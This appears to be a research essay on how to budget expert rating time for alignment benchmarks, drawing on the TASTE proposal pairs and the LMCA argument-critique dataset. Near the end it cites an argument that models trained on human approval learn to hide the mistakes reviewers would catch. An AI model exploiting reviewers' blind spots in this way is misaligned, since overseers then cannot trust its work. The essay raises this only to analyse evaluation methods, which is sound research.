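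Most models considered how well a proposal answered its prompt, although the instructions told raters to ignore this because all the proposals did so well enough. On pairs that shared a prompt, 42% of the models' written explanations relied mainly on it. Hiding the prompt raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by 17 points on average, though there were only 18 pairs.

Giving the models examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggested that they were picking up crude rules, such as which techniques a given researcher liked.

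Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was newer, more important or easier to complete. The models' answers about novelty correlated moderately with the researchers' labels (0.36 to 0.51). But the models' overall preferences were almost unrelated to those answers and instead tracked their answers about importance, which barely matched the labels. A proxy asked only about novelty might therefore predict researchers' choices better than one asked for an overall preference. Testing this would require new raters, because R1 supplied so many of this benchmark's labels that the pattern could reflect one person's fondness for new ideas.

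### A dataset that depends mostly on one rater

Cooper and colleagues work mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their paper appeared in July 2026 but describes the dataset as of September 2025, when it contained 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions. The positions came from books, blogs, coursework and other sources, and cover AI safety, ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and politics.

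In one position, the writer claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains a moral claim. This is wrong because the premise only reports what someone believes. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique finds the moral claim in the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral ones. Raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

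Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. *Centrality* is how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, and *strength* is how far the critique refutes them. The others are correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, focus on a single issue, and an overall score. Raters often agreed about how much damage a critique did but divided it differently between centrality and strength, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the product of the two.

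Emery Cooper gave 946 (65%) of the 1,458 ratings in the September 2025 version. Caspar Oesterheld gave 211, and four others gave the remaining 301. Rating a short position and its critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. If every item were short, the ratings would have taken 122 to 365 hours in total, and Cooper would have spent 79 to 237 hours on hers. Longer texts, rechecking and discussion would add to that.

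Relying on one main rater keeps the scores consistent and makes the dataset cheaper, but it also makes the reference standard largely one person's view. The overlapping ratings show how much this matters. Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of scores as

0.5 × gap in overall score + 0.2 × gap in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × gap in clarity + 0.1 × gap in correctness + 0.05 × gap in irrelevant material + 0.05 × gap in single-issue score

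For critiques too unclear to rate properly, they use only the overall and clarity scores. Two raters who differ by 0.2 on the overall score and on the product, and agree on everything else, are 0.14 apart. Oesterheld's scores and Cooper's first scores were about that far apart on average (0.139) on the 209 critiques they both rated. GPT-5, the best model Cooper and colleagues tested in 2025, was 0.208 away from Cooper on the same critiques.

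### Adding the critiques that split the model judges

Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques, and Cooper and colleagues chose many of these with a form of routing. Language models generated a large number of critiques, and the best available model judges rated them all. Before any human rated them, the team picked out the critiques on which the judges disagreed and selected from these by hand for variety and interest. This reserved expert time for critiques that are hard for current models.

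The team also added critiques that the judges had rated highly. Some of these turned out to be bad, which revealed some of the mistakes that all the judges shared. The team did not similarly check for good critiques that all the judges had rated low. A random sample of the rejected critiques would show how many good ones the judges had missed.

The team chose some critiques because good judges disagreed about them, so a model's score probably understates how well it would rate ordinary critiques. But a model could also do fairly well by recognizing style, because model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong. Raters did not see where a critique came from, but Cooper and colleagues admit that the raters could often tell.

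### The 52-critique test

To measure how reliable the ratings were, the team randomly selected 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, each without seeing the others' scores. They then discussed and revised the scores in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. Raters were supposed to change a score only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. If four to six people attended throughout, the meetings alone took 28 to 48 researcher-hours, or roughly half an hour to an hour per critique.

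Cooper rechecked most of her scores before the meetings and before seeing anyone else's. The table shows the distance of various scores from the average of everyone's final scores:

| Scores | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Cooper, first scores | 0.123 |
| Cooper, after rechecking | 0.077 |
| All raters, first scores | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| All raters, final scores | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

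Rechecking cut Cooper's distance from the final average by more than a third, from 0.123 to 0.077. Even if she ended up as close to it as any of the raters, at 0.058, rechecking accounts for (0.123 − 0.077) / (0.123 − 0.058) = 71% of her total improvement. If rechecking a critique took as long as rating a short one for the first time, it took 4 to 13 hours of one person's time, far less than the meetings.

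Several things make this result less clean than it looks:

- The final average includes Cooper's own final scores. With four raters, a score that is 0.12 away from the average of the other three is only 0.09 away from the average of all four. If her rechecked scores barely changed in the meetings, their distance from the *other* raters' average would be closer to 0.10 than to 0.077. Leaving each rater's own scores out of the average would fix this.
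- Cooper had given many of her first scores under earlier versions of the rubric, so part of the gain may come from applying the newer rubric.
- She had the best model judges' ratings at hand while rechecking. Cooper and colleagues felt that these helped little compared with the second look, but this was an impression. They did not compare rechecking with and without the models' ratings.

GPT-5's scores were further from the final average than any human rater's first scores. On the 23 critiques that all six people rated, the gap was much smaller, with GPT-5 0.153 from the average and the raters' first scores between 0.064 and 0.149 from it. The average includes the raters' scores but not GPT-5's, which puts GPT-5 at a slight disadvantage.

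Rechecking the reference scores also matters for testing models. A judge whose scores matched the final average exactly would still be 0.126 away from Cooper's first scores, but only 0.079 from her rechecked ones. Some of a model's apparent error against first scores therefore comes from the rater.

Discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to a difference of 0.3 or less. Most often, raters had disagreed because they read the position or critique differently or had different views of how much detail a critique needs. They came to agree on a critique's strength even when they held opposite views about its conclusion, which supports rating arguments rather than conclusions.

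Three large disagreements remained. One was about how to read a text, and another was about whether a position on housing had already allowed for the objection raised against it. The third concerned a critique of the claim that only other people's actions can make someone unfree. Its argument is that a person born without legs is as unfree as one whose legs were removed at birth by the government. Four raters gave the critique overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing they found the comparison.

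The raters in this test had an easier task than the researchers who scored proposals, because most of what they needed was in the text and they could reread it together when they disagreed. The proposal raters also had to predict how techniques would work and weigh novelty against feasibility.

### Newer models and a larger dataset

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the dataset, now called LMCA, had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. After the 52-critique test, the team had planned to have more critiques rated or checked twice, but the average number of ratings per critique fell from 1.53 to 1.46.

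The newer version uses a simpler score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The experts' ratings are noisy, so even the best possible judge would score only about 85, an estimate based on how closely the experts agreed with one another.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which also tests whether models' beliefs are consistent and how well they reason about decision theory. Opus 5 had the highest index score, at 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91, but scored only 51% on the proposal pairs. On LMCA, the best models were still well below the ceiling, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to approach it within about a year. The gap between Opus 5's two scores suggests that current models are much better at judging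 a written argument than at predicting which project a researcher would choose, though the small number of proposal pairs and the noise in their labels account for some of the gap.

Cooper and colleagues also use the ratings to have a model judge new critiques. They show the model the rubric and three existing critiques of a position with the experts' scores, and ask it to rate a fourth. They report that its ratings are fairly accurate, so an expert who has rated three critiques of a position could leave later ones to the model and check a random sample of its scores.

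## A rating budget for alignment researchers

Rating the TASTE proposals took 90 researcher-hours, and the published figures allow a rough comparison with other uses of that time. Neither Baig and colleagues nor Cooper and colleagues made this comparison, so I calculated the label values, totals and break-even points below myself.

### From agreement to the value of a label

Suppose every pair of proposals has a right answer. Two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

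A = q² + (1 − q)²

This rearranges to

2A − 1 = (2q − 1)²

Dorner and Hardt showed that if each label is correct with probability q, labeling errors multiply the measured gap between two models by 2q − 1. A test then needs 1/(2q − 1)² times as many pairs, so each label is worth (2q − 1)² of a perfect one. This equals 2A − 1, where A is the probability that two independent raters agree.

| Agreement | Each label is right | Worth, in perfect labels |
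|---|---|---|
| 53% (all first-round labels) | 62% of the time | 0.06 |
| 68% (strong confidence, after discussion) | 80% | 0.36 |
| 77% (finished benchmark) | 87% | 0.54 |

The model counts every disagreement as somebody's mistake, although about a fifth of the disputes in TASTE came from researchers weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently. It also assumes that the researchers are equally good. Their individual first-round agreement ranged from 45% to 61%, but with only 12 to 53 comparisons each, chance could explain most of that spread. The model's most doubtful assumption is that the researchers make mistakes independently.

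### What 90 hours buys

The unit in these calculations is one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt. TASTE had 45 prompts, four researchers and three pairs of proposals per prompt, which gave 540 possible preferences. Equal scores counted as no preference. The researchers stated 370 preferences before discussion and 353 after it, 65 of them with strong confidence. A held-out researcher also had a preference in 58 of those 65 cases, and the 68% is calculated from these 58.

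A researcher took 18 minutes to read and score the three proposals for one prompt, so 90 hours of solo work would cover 300 prompts and yield about 617 preferences.

| Design | Labels | Worth of each | Total, in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher per prompt, all labels kept | 617 | 0.06 | 37 |
| One researcher per prompt, strong confidence only | 127 | 0.18 | 23 |
| Two researchers, and a third where they disagree | 250 | 0.13 | 32 |
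| Two researchers, disputed pairs dropped | 163 | 0.21 | 35 |
| Four researchers, discussion, strong confidence only | 65 | 0.36 | 23 |
| One researcher who rechecks, a second on a fifth of prompts | 280 | unknown | 37 if agreement reaches 57% |

The designs with a second or third researcher would do slightly worse in practice than in the table, because the table assumes that the later raters never score two proposals equally. A third researcher would also have to read most prompts, since a prompt with three pairs usually contains at least one dispute.

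The cheapest design comes out best on these totals, but that result depends on the 53% figure, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 328 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the 617 labels could be worth between zero and about 100 perfect labels. The 65 filtered labels are worth between 8 and 39 perfect labels. After discussion, agreement on the unfiltered labels was 49%, which is another reason to doubt that the 53% reflects real skill.

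Baig and colleagues also tried something close to the cheap design. Raters chose between reworded human proposals and model-written ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. They preferred each kind about half the time and agreed with one another about half the time, so the results could not show whether the human proposals were better. The team concluded that the raters had needed more time and a discussion. If only one person had rated each pair, the team would not have known that the ratings were so noisy.

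The evidence for combining filtering with discussion goes beyond the 58 comparisons. All seven researchers who gave strong labels after discussion agreed with held-out colleagues more often on those labels than on their first-round labels, although some gave only two to four strong labels after discussion. For pairs from different prompts with a two-point gap in scores, agreement on strong labels was 59% before discussion and 79% after. Many of those pairs share a proposal, so they provide less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

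The totals also matter less when individual labels have to be right. Many weak labels can together show which of two models is the better judge, but a single label that is right 62% of the time is little help to a program choosing which project to fund.

Rechecking is hard to compare with the other options because nobody measured it on proposals. If the main researcher spends 18 minutes on a prompt and 18 more on a second look, and a colleague rates every fifth prompt, 90 hours cover about 136 prompts. The resulting labels would match the solo total if they agreed with other researchers' labels 57% of the time. A second look could catch misreadings, the main cause of 17% of the disputes. But discussion should catch them at least as well, and discussion did not raise agreement on the unfiltered labels.

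Rechecking is much easier to justify for written arguments. At 10 minutes per rating, one rater who scores and rechecks every critique and a second who scores a fifth of them can cover about 245 critiques in 90 hours of combined work. Four raters following the procedure of the 52-critique test, with its long meetings, would cover about 72. Rechecking alone brought Cooper's scores closer to the panel's final average. Although it is uncertain how much closer, rating three times as many critiques is a good trade for most purposes.

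### When a model is worth adding

A language model could rate far more proposals than the researchers can. Under the formula for combining a proxy with expert labels, its ratings can save at most a fraction r² of the expert hours, where r is the correlation between the model's labels and the experts'. If each proposal in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, and the model does not favor either position, r is twice the model's accuracy minus 1.

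| Judge matches researchers' labels | r | Largest saving | Hours saved out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 4% | 4 |
| 69% | 0.38 | 14% | 13 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 25% | 22 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 29% | 26 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 49% | 44 |

If an expert label costs $50 and a proxy label costs $0.05, as in the earlier example, the first two savings fall to about 3% and 12%.

In the tests by Baig and colleagues, Fable 5 scored 60% overall. It scored 69% on pairs from different prompts when it could see the prompts, but only 31% on the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. A program choosing among several answers to one question would be comparing answers that share a prompt, so it could not rely on the 69% score.

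With few expert labels, r must be even higher for the proxy to help. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the exact condition for normally distributed data: with n expert labels, the proxy improves the estimate only if r is at least 1/√(n − 2). A 60% judge needs at least 27 expert labels to help, and a 55% judge needs 102. Preferences are not normally distributed, so these numbers are only a guide.

Checking the judge can take more researcher time than the judge saves. Reliably telling a 60% judge from chance takes about 190 labeled pairs, or roughly 190 researcher-hours at TASTE's rate, and such a judge saves at most four hours in 90. A 75% judge can be told from chance with about 30 pairs and saves up to a quarter of the hours. I would use 75% as the threshold for proposals. A project less sure of its judge can give the model's labels a smaller weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*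 (2026) notes that the estimate stays right on average for any weight fixed beforehand.

Noise in the researchers' own labels also limits the saving. Even a judge that always picked the right proposal would correlate imperfectly with noisy labels, with an r² of 2A − 1. It could save 54% on labels like the finished benchmark's and 6% on unfiltered solo labels. All of these savings apply to averages, such as the share of pairs in which researchers prefer one method's proposals, not to the verdict on any single proposal.

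### Practices that carry over

The retina and X-ray projects gave test items more readers than training items. Alignment projects have an additional reason to do this. They have no external check like a biopsy, so they can only find out how noisy their labels are by having several people rate the same items. Once researchers have used overlapping ratings on a test set to confirm that single ratings are better than chance, they can collect just one rating per training item.

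Written definitions help where raters differ about the rules. Under the TASTE instructions, for example, repeating a widely read paper counts against a proposal, but duplicating a colleague's unpublished work does not. The instructions gave no weights for importance, feasibility and novelty. Adding weights would raise agreement, but only by imposing one person's priorities on every rater. Scoring the three qualities separately would let whoever uses the ratings choose the weights.

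The rubric for arguments is much longer, but it still left gaps. For example, one critique of the position that selecting a deaf embryo is morally like deafening a newborn relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it harms a particular person. That view appeals to many people but has well-known problems, and Cooper and colleagues did not always agree whether to rate the critique at face value or in light of those problems. A rule about what background knowledge raters should assume would take little time to write.

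Their experience also suggests that meetings could start with large gaps between scores and any gaps near 0 or 1. Discussing small gaps near the ends of the scale usually revealed a clear cause, while gaps of less than 0.3 in the middle occasionally seemed to have no concrete cause.

A random audit is easy to arrange when one person does most of the rating. In ten hours, a second rater could score about 60 short critiques. Cooper already rechecked the scores where she differed most from the strongest model judges, so a random sample of the rest could reveal mistakes that she and the models share. A second rater's scores would show how often the two raters agree, but not who is right when they disagree.

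Expert-written rubrics are the least certain to transfer to alignment research. Giving the models the researchers' general instructions raised Fable 5 from 46% to 60%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%, and Opus 5 from 46% to only 51%, but all three gains are uncertain because the test had 92 pairs. HealthBench's physicians instead wrote separate criteria for each conversation. An alignment researcher could do the same for each prompt, listing what a good study of that question must measure and which earlier results it must go beyond. A less experienced rater or a model could then check proposals against the list. Neither 2026 dataset includes rubrics of this kind.

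Hospitals had already paid for the X-ray reports that became labels, and selection meetings are a similar resource for research programs. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in the first selection round for the Anthropic Fellows Program without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. If selectors recorded their individual scores and reasons before discussing the proposals, each round would yield dozens of rated proposals with little extra work. As with X-ray reports, the scores could depend on facts missing from the proposals, such as who would supervise the project.

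### What medicine and law had that alignment lacks

No biopsy or senior lawyer can settle whether a research proposal is good. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research is hard to check because it involves tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding which research directions deserve resources. Other sciences correct such mistakes when work built on them fails, as physicists did with the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Waiting for failure is dangerous in alignment, where the failure could be the release of a misaligned AI system.

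Agreement between researchers can overstate the accuracy of their labels. Suppose all researchers share a blind spot that makes them prefer the wrong proposal in one pair out of five. If their mistakes on the other pairs are independent, 77% agreement would mean that each label is right about 66% of the time, compared with 87% if all their mistakes were independent. Adding raters from the same community would not reveal the problem. Baig and colleagues recruited all ten researchers through one fellowship program and one research center.

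Bowkis and colleagues expect structured discussion and better-trained judges to be insufficient, because human judgment itself is limited. They offer no experiment on this point, and their standard, a trustworthy assessment that a future AI system is safe, is much harder for raters to meet than choosing among fellowship projects. Their more pressing warning is that a model trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers miss. Ratings based on six minutes of reading are therefore safer for testing models than for training them to write proposals.

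The field's small size also causes practical problems. One TASTE researcher ended a dispute by telling the other, "if you think A is nicer, I respect that." One chest X-ray project used anonymous comments, but these may help less here because alignment researchers may recognize a colleague's argument even without a name.

When researchers have good reasons to differ, a single reference label discards information. Guan and colleagues modeled eye doctors individually, but only those who had graded at least 1,000 photographs. Each researcher in TASTE rated about 54 proposals. A project of this size can keep every rater's scores and report how well a model predicts each rater, but it has too little data to learn anyone's taste reliably.

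### Borrowing known answers

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing raters' judgment on finished research whose results they have not seen. A rater could read the plans of two completed projects and predict which produced the stronger result. This tests expectations about how techniques will work, which were the largest single cause of dispute in TASTE, at 23%. It does not test judgments of a project's importance, and in a small field many raters will already know the results.

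Measured outcomes can replace raters altogether on some tasks. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models and 24 human experts design experiments on eight AI research problems and measured how much compute each needed to reach a given score. The best expert attempts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But each of these problems came with a score to improve, and a proposal about future deceptive models has no such score.

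*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. This comparison needs no panel of raters, but it rewards a model for predicting what researchers will publish, so proposing a neglected project that deserved funding would count against the model.

### One way to divide the hours

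For a new test set of proposals, I would split the 90 hours like this:

1. **Pilot, 10 hours.** Four researchers rate and discuss five prompts, then rewrite the instructions.
2. **Rating, 54 hours.** Two researchers independently rate each of 90 new prompts.
3. **Discussion, about 13 hours.** The two discuss a prompt only if at least one of them has strong confidence, which at TASTE's rates would be about 33 prompts.
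4. **Check, 9 hours.** A third researcher rates 30 of the prompts that produced strong labels, without seeing the earlier scores.
5. **Known answers, 4 hours.** Raters predict the results of about 20 pairs of finished projects that they have not read about.

If the skipped discussions would not have produced many strong labels, this plan yields about as many as TASTE did, from twice as many prompts. The recorded TASTE ratings include each researcher's confidence before and after discussion, so they could be used to check this. The third researcher's scores would measure agreement on the strong labels to within about 12 points, as in TASTE. Twenty pairs of finished projects are too few to rank the raters, but the results would accumulate if every later round included another twenty.
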